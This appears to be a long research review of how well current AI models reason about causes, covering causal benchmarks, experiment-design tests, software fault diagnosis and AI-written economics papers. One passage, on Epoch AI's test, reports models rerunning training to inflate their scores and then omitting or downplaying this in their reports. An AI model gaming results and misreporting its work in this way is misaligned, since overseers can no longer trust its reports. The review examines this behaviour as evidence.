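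The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 put the six models in the same order when it did the grading, and the grades agreed fairly well with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.83, against 0.94 between the human judges). But Wang and colleagues give no scores for answers written by people. We don't know whether a good historian would get 95 or 60, so we can't tell from a score of 64.6 how far GPT-5.5 is from professional standards.

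### How people do on the same questions

People can do their jobs despite making causal mistakes, so a fair test of premise 1 should compare models with people. Psychologists have done this with colliders.

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same questions that 48 New York University students had answered in an earlier experiment. In one of the experiment's stories, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Participants were told some facts about a society and estimated the probability of another on a scale from 0 to 100.

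Two patterns show whether someone is reasoning about causes or only about what goes together. Suppose that high urbanisation and low interest in religion are independent causes of high mobility in a society. If we know that a society has high mobility and then learn that it is highly urbanised, we should think low interest in religion less likely, because urbanisation already explains the mobility. Psychologists call this explaining away. If we know nothing about the society's mobility, learning that it is highly urbanised should not change our estimate of its interest in religion. Someone who relies on association will think that each cause makes the other more likely in both situations.

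The students explained away only weakly, and they wrongly treated one cause as a sign of the other. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro failed to explain away at all. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models, most of them newer. Most explained away much more than the students did and treated the two causes as independent. In a related analysis, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) found that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. The 2026 study also replaced the names with random ten-character strings, so that models could not use what they had read about religion or cities. It also added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost the same way throughout. The irrelevant sentences weakened explaining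 away in many models, and asking them to think step by step largely restored it.

The models look better than the students, but they may be making a different mistake. They mostly answered as if the two causes in the story were the only ones, whereas the students allowed for others. How much explaining away is reasonable depends on this assumption. Suppose that each cause is present half the time and always produces the effect, and that the effect has occurred. If nothing else can produce it, the second cause must be present when the first is absent, and has its usual 50% chance when the first is present, a difference of 50 points. But if the effect also happens two times in three when both causes are absent, the chance of the second cause is 60% without the first and 50% with it. That ten-point difference is about what the students showed.

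So the students may have been sensible to allow for other causes, since social mobility obviously has more than two. That does not excuse their treating independent causes as related. The experiment also cannot show who was right about the probabilities, because the stories never specified how common the causes were or whether to consider others. It is correct to assume that a textbook exercise mentions everything relevant, but a doctor who assumed that her patient's illness must be one of the two mentioned in the referral letter would miss any other illness.

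### What a written question supplies

Premise 1 is false for good current models if it is read as a flat statement about situations described to them. Qwen solved seven-variable graphs that nobody had published, and no text on the internet explains how random strings of characters affect one another. The swapped graphs show that a model can change its answer for the right reason. The CLadder critique shows that the test was easy to pass in the wrong way. This removes what had looked like good evidence that models can reason about causes, but it doesn't count much against that conclusion. Pearl complained in 2023 that a user had to start coaxing a model again whenever the same causal structure appeared in a new story. That is no longer true of the best models on questions like these.

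Better tests with written questions could strengthen or overturn that judgement. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program that generates the questions secret, or always reporting how well a simple method scores after training on the public questions. The second suggestion takes little work, and it would have shown earlier researchers that scoring 87% on CLadder requires no causal reasoning. Including questions on which the known shortcuts give the wrong answer would help even more.

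But whoever writes a question has usually done part of the analysis already, by choosing and naming the variables and stating which of them affect which or which are independent. A CLadder question about the hospital would mention that severity affects who gets the drug, whereas an analyst receives a spreadsheet with a column headed "severity" and has to think to ask when the nurses filled it in.

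A written test could include some of this by leaving out a crucial fact and giving credit for asking about it. Benchmarks that accept only yes or no don't let the model ask, and the dispute over GPT-5.2's hedging shows that such answers are hard to grade even when a test allows them. The model would have to ask about that fact, not just say that more information would be useful. It would then have to use the reply, or run a trial if nobody at the hospital remembers what the nurses did.

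## Can models find causes by experiment?

An engineer who wants to know why a factory's output has dropped could check dozens of readings and settings, and every test takes time and materials. A doctor ordering scans and an analyst planning a price trial also have to choose what to try. A model could answer every written causal question correctly and still choose tests badly, so the employer would have to keep the person who chooses them. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents choose by giving them a failing system or a research problem and a limited number of experiments.

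### A failing greenhouse and 15 experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates production systems whose output has dropped, including greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. A structural causal model that the agent can't see determines what happens in each "world". The agent reads a report listing about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and it has 15 experiments to find out what went wrong. It can record 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also write code to analyse the data.

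One greenhouse is irrigated about 12 times a day, but the best setting is nearly 26. Too little irrigation starts a hidden chain of events that damages the leaves and reduces yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because all three vary with the planting cohort, which isn't in the data. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three other controls are harmful above a certain dose. Raising irrigation to the best setting increases a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

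In some other worlds, the records suggest the opposite of the right action. Suppose half of a greenhouse's beds are weak and half are strong. Growers water the weak beds 14 times a day and the strong ones 10 times, and each extra watering adds 25 grams to a bed's yield.

| Yield in grams | Weak beds | Strong beds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice (14 and 10 waterings) | 640 | 740 | 690 |
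| 10 waterings for every bed | 540 | 740 | 640 |
| 14 waterings for every bed | 640 | 840 | 740 |

In the records, the beds that get more water yield 100 grams less. An agent that trusted this pattern would cut watering to 10 times a day everywhere and lose another 50 grams. The statistician could correct for severity because the hospital's records included it, but the watering records don't show which beds are weak. The agent has to change the watering on a fresh batch and measure the yield.

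The agent also has to decide which controls to test. Trying all 25 separately, each at a higher and a lower setting, would take 50 experiments. The agent can change several at once, but then it can't tell which one had the effect, and a harmful change may hide the benefit of a useful one.

When the agent recommends a fix, the researchers simulate it and measure the system's true objective, which the agent never observes. They then calculate

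score = improvement from the agent's fix ÷ improvement from the best fix that a computer search found

A fix passes if it scores at least 0.9. If the best fix for the greenhouse is the irrigation setting alone, a passing fix must raise the yield to about 1,005 grams. The agent must also explain the failure by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause (leaf damage, in the greenhouse), listing the misleading correlates, and saying in which direction each useful control works.

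GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models did so in fewer than 4%. The models found working fixes more often than they explained them, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of world. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for six of the nine kinds.

| Share of worlds fixed | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
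|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause (as with irrigation) | 65% | 61% | 83% |
| The records suggest the wrong direction | 38% | 39% | 56% |
| Only a middle dose works | 37% | 61% | 72% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 50% | 61% |
| Two independent causes | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The two GPT models each tried six worlds of each kind three times, so 6% means one success in 18 attempts. When a problem had two independent causes, agents rarely recommended fixes for both. After removing one cause, an agent sees the output improve and may conclude that it is done. This is a serious weakness for professional use, because a factory can have two faults at once, as a patient can have two illnesses.

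The agents had more trouble choosing experiments than recognising success. Across all the models, agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Both GPT models tested a useful control on its own and in the helpful direction in nearly nine worlds out of ten, but they ran a working fix in only about half. Their failed answers mostly lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 tested in the helpful direction in only 44% of worlds. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation, and without one a manager can't tell when the fix will stop working.

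A companion test supports this reading. Its questions specified the effect to measure, and nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the simpler ones correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of those nine models, but it repaired almost nothing when it had to work out what to measure.

Memory was also part of the problem. At each turn, the agent saw only the latest result and its own notes, much like the models that Patel compares to saxophone students with written instructions. When the researchers showed Astra the full conversation instead, its rate of correct fixes with correct explanations rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Sol didn't improve. Results vary a lot between runs. Sol, for example, scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same worlds. But all three of Astra's ordinary runs scored below 50%, so its gain is probably real.

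### A script that does almost as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a short script to compare with the agents. It records one batch of units and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of one or two of them. The script fixed 51% of worlds, more than every model except Astra, which fixed 53%.

The script uses correlations only to choose what to test, and then relies on the test result. A correlation with the wrong sign does little harm because the script tries both directions. In the greenhouse with weak and strong beds, it would try less water, which would lower the yield, and then more water, which would raise it.

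The best agent barely beat this simple script, so ACED gives little reason to think that models are especially good at experiments. But the script's performance also counts against premise 2, because it found the right fix in half of the worlds by following a routine, without causal understanding. Someone who understood confounding had to write the routine, but only once, like the statistician who wrote the hospital's monthly procedure.

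The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. When Astra had the full conversation, it fixed 65% of worlds. The script never fixed a world with two independent causes or one in which a treatment harmed a subgroup. These worlds make up two-ninths of the benchmark, so the script must have fixed about two-thirds of the rest.

The agents are harder to compare with professionals, because no engineers tried to repair the systems. People contributed to the data only by labeling 48 steps of the agents' work in the companion test. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random, so nothing an agent has read about irrigation helps it. This prevents it from reciting an answer, but in a real system an agronomist would use such knowledge to rule out most of the 25 controls before testing any. The synthetic systems also leave out measurement error and change over time. An engineer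 with 15 experiments and no useful background knowledge might do better or worse than 43%.

Premise 1 is still too strong as a claim about experiments, because Astra repaired about half of the systems without any text to copy the answers from. But few employers would leave a factory to an agent that fixes half of the faults there.

### Diagnosing software failures

Models, like software engineers, can use background knowledge when they look for causes. A large website may consist of hundreds of connected programs, and a fault in one often produces errors in another. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 recorded failures from public datasets. Engineers had caused the faults deliberately, so their sources were known. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both run in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, each ranked a correct source first in about 87% of cases. The best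 method without a language model did so in 39%, and random guessing would do so in about 5%.

In one case, a faulty configuration stopped an online shop's inventory program from receiving requests. The shopping-cart program, which depended on it, began to produce errors, but the inventory program produced none. Two of the statistical methods looked for measurements that had risen, so inventory's request count, which had fallen, ranked second to last among 373.

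An agent running GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, found 1,291 log entries in which inventory had refused the cart's connections. It then confirmed that requests to inventory had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none, and named inventory as the cause. The errors all pointed to the cart, so the diagnosis depended on prior knowledge that a refused connection usually means a problem with the service that refused it.

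Fixed procedures did much worse here than in ACED. On three mid-tier models, five published agents with partly built-in procedures found the culprit in 16% to 53% of cases. Simple set-ups that left the model free to investigate found it in 65% to 77%. Every ACED world has the same form, so one routine suits most of them, whereas software fails in many ways. In the inventory case, one agent's program selected a procedure that never read the logs, and the agent blamed the cart. Bi and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the fixed procedures cause the lower accuracy, because they didn't test an otherwise identical agent without them.

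These agents could only read recorded data, whereas an engineer on duty might restart a program to see whether the errors stopped. Naming the culprit is also easier than explaining the failure. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traced how faults had spread between programs and compared this with agents' reports from 5,000 investigations. Agents often named the right culprit but gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread. The paper cites a similar result from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where 76% found a correct culprit but only 61.5% followed a verified path from it to the symptoms.

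In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Lyu (2026) reports that in 33% of cases on one system and 29% on another, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. GPT-5 is now an old model, and better instructions can help. When Lu and colleagues added steps that made agents check their claims against the data, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35 percentage points. Until such checks are reliable, an engineer will want to see the evidence herself before shutting down a payment system.

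### Models against human researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models directly with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks, which included selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The experts and models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one specialised chip. At least two experts tried each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and the researchers kept the best human attempt.

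They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, and its attempts cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37) favours the model.

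Another part of the study comes close to testing causal understanding as the argument defines it. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier ones. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with a simple rule that predicts the last score will repeat. The models' error was halfway between this rule's error and the minimum that random variation allows, so the models could often anticipate the effect of a change, though far from perfectly.

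The experts were better at judging whether a result could be due to chance. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a run. Without such repeats, a researcher may credit a new method with an improvement that was due to chance.

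*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which luck played a larger part. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for slower training, and Sol seems to have copied earlier methods.

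Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance alone. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report omitted its reruns.

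Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. But the transcripts show both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores, so a lack of causal understanding can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the reason, an employer would have to pay someone to check such reports.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human paper's result, though they had probably seen the paper during training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it too but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. Both models had trouble carrying out a good idea even though they already had it.

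But Epoch AI set a demanding standard. It picked a human method that had worked well enough to become a paper, and many ideas researchers try don't work that well. We don't know how many good researchers would have matched that method with the same computing time and no internet. The test also covers only one invention, whereas TasteVal compared models with people who attempted the same tasks.

### When trial and error is enough

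Opus 5.5 can outperform experts on TasteVal and still fail most of ACED because on TasteVal, unlike on ACED, it can get a reliable score for each attempt, typically within ten minutes. It can keep whatever raises the score without knowing why it works, just as the script can find an irrigation setting without a theory of plants. AI agents could work the same way in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of reducing failures such as deception in language models, because public benchmarks scored each attempt. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

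Jaffe and Sherburn tested the score's importance by withholding it on four tasks. Without it, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts could see their scores, so the second figure understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions. Opus 5.0 also responded sensibly, often building a substitute test from public data. Still, a drop of about half suggests that much of its success depended on having a reliable score to optimize.

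Epoch AI's models had a score to aim at too, but they also needed a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions on TasteVal and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so a participant could win by combining known methods well. Timing may also explain part of the difference. The two models that had not seen the human paper were older than Opus 5.5, and efficiency on TasteVal has been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

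In all of these studies, someone else had chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where chance would give 50% and the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. Researchers' preferences are an imperfect guide to which project would succeed, but they affect which projects get funding.

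Background knowledge partly explains why Astra did so much better on software failures than on ACED. A refused connection means much the same on any website, so Astra could use what it had learned from text, which ACED's designers had deliberately prevented. The software task also required only naming the faulty component, while an ACED repair requires the right controls at the right dose. Most professionals work between these extremes, with knowledge that usually applies but fails in some cases.

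Jobs also differ in how easily they allow experiments. An online shop comparing two page designs may get thousands of responses a day, so an agent could run its trials much as Opus 5.5 ran experiments on TasteVal. A doctor can't run trials that quickly, so she has to combine what she knows with a few observations to decide which test is worth doing. Agents are still unreliable at this, especially when there are two causes to find, as in the ACED worlds where nearly all of them failed.

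## Economic research as a test: a profession whose product is causal inference

Economists who want to know how a higher minimum wage affects jobs can rarely run an experiment, because governments don't set minimum wages at random. Instead, they look for a past event that resembles an experiment and argue that the resemblance is close enough. Universities, central banks and ministries pay them largely to make that argument. If a lack of causal understanding prevents AI from taking over skilled work, empirical economics should be among the last professions it replaces.

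### Comparing places before and after a change

Suppose a data centre opens in a county, and residents ask whether it has raised their electricity bills. An economist can compare prices there with prices in a county that has no data centre.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with the data centre | 12 cents | 15 cents | +3 cents |
| County without one | 11 cents | 13.5 cents | +2.5 cents |

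Prices rose in both counties, so the data centre probably did not cause the whole 3-cent rise. Subtracting the second county's rise leaves an estimated effect of 0.5 cents. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The estimate is correct only if, without the data centre, the price in the first county would also have risen by 2.5 cents. It might have risen by less, since a company may choose a county because it expects power there to stay cheap. If the price would have risen by only 1.5 cents, the data centre added 1.5 cents, three times the estimate. No one can observe what the price would have been, so the economist has to defend the assumption. She can check whether the two counties' prices moved together in earlier years, find out how the company chose its site, and answer critics who propose other explanations.

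### Choosing the research design

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested whether a model can both design such a study and calculate the result. Its 174 questions come from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. GPT-5.3 with reasoning received each question, the data and a description of the variables. It had to name the research strategy, the treatment, the outcome and the factors to adjust for, and then estimate the effect. It chose the right strategy in 81% of cases but got the whole design right in only 38%.

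Many of the failures are less serious than that figure suggests. Forty-four questions called for a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost. GPT-5.3 recognised the strategy in 42 of them but got the full design right in five. In 28, it called the effect a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key used "conditional" instead of "local". Many economists use the model's term for these designs, and accepting it would raise the overall score to as much as 54%.

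Another 24 failures came from data on home visits to infants, which the model treated as a randomised trial even though the description didn't call it one. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. But the original programme was a randomised trial, and a statistician later removed some of the treated children to make the data harder to analyse. The error may have come from training data about the original trial, and an economist who had read about that trial could make the same mistake.

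Errors about what to adjust for are more worrying, because in the hospital example that choice reversed the conclusion. They occurred in about 70% of the difference-in-differences designs that the model got wrong. When asked whether quotas for women in parliament affect health spending, the model adjusted for nothing, while the reference answer adjusted for five earlier characteristics of each country.

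The model also missed some clever designs. One published study examined whether growing up with more sisters changes men's views on gender roles. It depended on someone thinking to use the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as a natural experiment. GPT-5.3 only adjusted for other variables.

Even so, the model's estimates were often usable. Of the 174 estimates, 83% fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval, and only two pointed significantly in the opposite direction. In about one case in five, however, either the model's estimate or the reference estimate was statistically significant, but not both. Sawarni and colleagues didn't give the questions to economists, and they accepted only one design for each question, although several might be defensible.

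GPT-5.3 is no longer a leading model. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested newer models on invented data sets, each with a story describing what affects what. In one story, soil permeability affects both erosion and farmers' decisions to irrigate, but nobody has measured it. Some questions can't be answered from the data, and a model gets credit on those only for saying so. On the 34 or so tasks with right-or-wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra averaged 96%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's numerical estimates were about as accurate as those of GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download.

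Astra is clearly good at working out what follows from a described causal structure, but economists doing real research aren't given such a description. In *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models the background to a policy from each of 744 published studies, but not the causal structure, and asked them to design a complete study, including its assumptions and how to test them. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 and chose the same statistical model as the published study 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues contrast their test with CauSciBench, an earlier benchmark of 305 questions that supplies the data and focuses on calculation.

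Economists can study the same tax reform in several good ways, so a design that differs from the published one isn't necessarily wrong. GPT-5.1 is also older than Astra, and Astra's much higher score on CausalDS could reflect a better model or an easier problem. Running Astra on InterveneBench would help separate these two explanations.

### Checking 4,452 published articles

Leading economics journals require authors to publish their data and code, so a machine can check much of their work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 articles in five top journals and compare the output with the published findings. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for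 Anthropic.

The 78% includes every article with a discrepancy, even a misprint in an appendix, so it isn't the share of articles that reached the wrong conclusion. If an article contains 300 numbers and each has a 0.5% chance of differing from what the code produces, the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, which is also 78%.

Studies with human checking give a rough idea of how many errors matter. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reanalysed 110 articles from those fields and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. When the analysis was varied, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. Separately, the firm Refine used AI models to review 100 papers that top journals accepted in 2026, and a person looked again for serious errors. According to The Economist, quoted by Cowen (2026) in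 *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, this exercise found 4,158 issues but a grave error in only one paper in ten. Neither exercise checked the 3,460 flags.

An AI can also flag an error where there is none. Someone recently used Claude Opus 5.5 to flag 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that an astrophysicist examined some of them and found the published claims defensible. A mismatch between code and a printed number is easier to settle, because anyone with the files can rerun the code.

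Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on a few observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit, such as one household or one country, changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A change of that size doesn't always matter, because an estimate close to zero can double and still be negligible. The model sped up a calculation more than tenfold in 496 articles, and in 923 it developed an analysis that the original didn't contain.

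That last result comes closest to new research, though the new analyses kept the original articles' assumptions. The model worked like a very fast research assistant to economists who had already found a way to identify the effect. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) left more to their agents, which received only the data and a description of the method for 48 social science papers and had to write the code themselves. Cowen's extract from The Economist reports that discrepancies stemmed about equally from the papers and the agents, and that with better models a larger share stemmed from the papers.

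### Papers written unattended

In August 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, built a system called Paperwright. It uses Claude to write economics papers without human help after the first request. As Furman explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, Claude finds a question, reads the literature, gathers and analyses data, writes the paper and revises it after simulated peer review. It also checks every number and quotation against its source.

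One 65-page paper estimates the effect of data centres on electricity prices. Claude used air pollution permits to date the opening of the first data centre in each of 182 American counties between 2001 and 2024, and followed prices for the next six years. It found no detectable change in what households paid. The paper's more cautious range runs from about a 5% fall to a 4.5% rise, so a monthly bill of $150 could have risen by nearly $7.

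The main estimate uses counties rather than utilities, an important point that the simulated referees left open. If one utility serves two counties and charges both the same rate, a data centre in one will raise prices in both. Comparing the two counties would then show no effect, even if every household was paying more. A good human referee would press the author on how often this happens.

The request for this paper was also about 200 words long. In it, Furman posed the causal question, chose counties that had no data centre yet as the comparison group, suggested using permits to date the openings and named the statistical methods. So the paper is good evidence that a model can carry out a research design, but weaker evidence that it can devise one.

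In the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), Furman describes a harder case for the system. He typed one sentence asking what Britain's minimum wage increase did to jobs, incomes and poverty, and had a 90-page paper three hours later. Length and speed aren't evidence that the paper is right, and Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers he has posted.

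The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague used an AI verifier to check 1,000 AI-written papers from a larger project called APE, according to the article that Cowen quotes. All of them had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, some of which invalidated the main result. These counts aren't directly comparable with Refine's figure of one in ten for top journals, which comes from a different checking method, and those journals reject most of what they receive. Still, relying on an unchecked APE paper would be a large risk.

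### Would current AI be better than 20 White House economists?

In October 2026 Furman said that if he were running the Council of Economic Advisers today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI over 20 staff (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). He added that the council would still need people for meetings, the press and Congress, but said that those tasks took up only a fraction of its time and that machines were faster and more reliable at most of the rest.

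Former colleagues objected. In Irwin's *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (2026), Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, argues that its analysis has to fit the president's agenda and even where the president is travelling that day, so advisers must be able to judge what the situation calls for. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked at the council, asks where senior economists will come from without junior jobs. Members of Furman's staff later founded a budget research centre and ran economic policy at the Treasury.

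Furman replied in November with *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He regretted the provocative example but made a larger claim, that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 people did when he ran it. He also thinks AI could do 95% of his first job there, as a junior economist in the 1990s. The other 5% included finding a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz, then a senior colleague, who had spilled something on his.

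Furman doesn't think seniority protects anyone. He argues that an experienced economist who spends the day analysing data and emailing the results is at risk, while a junior employee at the neighbouring National Economic Council is safer because the job is largely running meetings and building coalitions. Causal skill plays little part in his argument, and he sees the people whose work is closest to causal inference as easier to replace.

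His figure of ten is a former chair's judgement, not the result of a trial. Sahm's strongest objection is that he counts tasks and overlooks the council's purpose. In a Bloomberg column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), she argues that the council exists above all to stop bad ideas. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was a memo he wrote there in the 1960s, against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal. Staff on leave from universities have less to lose by saying no, and newcomers often notice what experienced colleagues no longer question, whereas AI models, she writes, tend not to object.

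She also recalls the president asking why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans couldn't come up with $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. Her team searched every data set it could find. Sahm thinks AI would have sped up the search but not improved the answer, because nobody knew the answer. That reason is weaker now that models have solved mathematical problems nobody had solved before. But economists may also need to collect new facts, and Sahm later ran the survey that includes the $400 question.

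### Models that leave out the warning

Sahm's claim that AI models tend not to object has some experimental support. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six business findings that did not establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, which might only reflect the size and industry of the firms that adopt it. Half of the prompts asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, and the other half asked for advice to present at a management meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group.

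| Share of cautious answers | Academic request | Management advice | Advice after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The reminder was one sentence asking the model to reconsider in terms of causal relationships. The last column comes from a second round of the advice requests, in which the first answers were about as incautious as before. The reminder named no particular problem, so the models must have been able to find the problems themselves.

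Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation because it varied the requests and not the training. The academic prompt also asked about causes outright, so its high scores show what the models can do when reminded, not what they do by default. Results also depended on how the request for advice was worded. When the wording implied that some action would be taken, only one answer in 200 was cautious, but when a manager asked how to judge the matter, 34 of 40 were. Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own, though its scores matched Okumura's on 90% of the 50 answers that Okumura scored blind.

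An office could deal with this with little effort by sending every recommendation back with the same reminder, or by having a second model look for objections. Advisers would still have to get a president to listen. A staff economist who argues in the meeting or refuses to sign a memo is harder to ignore than a warning in the fourth paragraph of a machine's report.

### What machines now do and what economists still do

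Models can now do most of the coding, estimation, checking and drafting, but somebody still has to review the results, as the errors in the APE papers show. Economists already use models for some of the writing. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran a commercial detector on working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It classified at least one passage as AI-written in roughly a quarter of them, up from almost none in 2022.

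People are still better at finding a question worth asking and a new way to answer it. The article Cowen quotes mentions a comparison in which APE papers differed from published ones mostly in their ideas, not their execution. In another study, an AI referee graded 981 AI papers and 41 human ones on qualities such as the novelty of the question. The AI papers scored higher in fields with a large literature than in other fields, while the human papers scored equally well in all of them. The AI referee may be biased, but the result fits the sibling example, where GPT-5.3 had learned the standard methods but missed the unusual idea.

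Someone also has to take responsibility for the work. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar 2026) describes an anonymous audit in which AI agents reported problems in the research of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, shortly before the American midterm elections. Zucman called the promotion of the audit a hit job. The audit's author didn't share the data or code, so readers couldn't tell whether the economists or the agents had made the mistakes.

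Economics is therefore evidence against the claim that causal work is safe from AI. A study depends on causal judgement at a few points, such as the choice of comparison, and models can do much of the work in between. A few economists can therefore supply that judgement for many more studies than before. Whether the profession shrinks depends on demand for research. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, told Irwin's readers that after he built AI tools at two federal offices, the offices needed more economists because people asked for more research. At Furman's ratio of ten people to 35, the council would have to produce three and a half times as much analysis to keep everyone busy, and the president would need time to use it.

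## How much professional work can models complete from start to finish?

Economists work mostly with text, data and code, which suits language models unusually well. Tests of how much models can finish alone in other kinds of work have produced very different results. In October 2025, one group of researchers reported that the best model's work was at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of tasks. Another group, which used different tasks and judged the work differently, reported that the best agent could complete 2.5% of freelance projects.

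### Comparing finished work with a professional's

The higher figure comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI. The researchers chose 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a person's work with a model's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, as Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

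That doesn't mean GPT-5.2 Pro could do 74% of these people's jobs. Each request supplied all the necessary information, and the model had one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. OpenAI also left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people, which often connects a job's other tasks. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

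An expert who delegates such a task also has to check the result, and do the work herself if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate her total time as

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task herself

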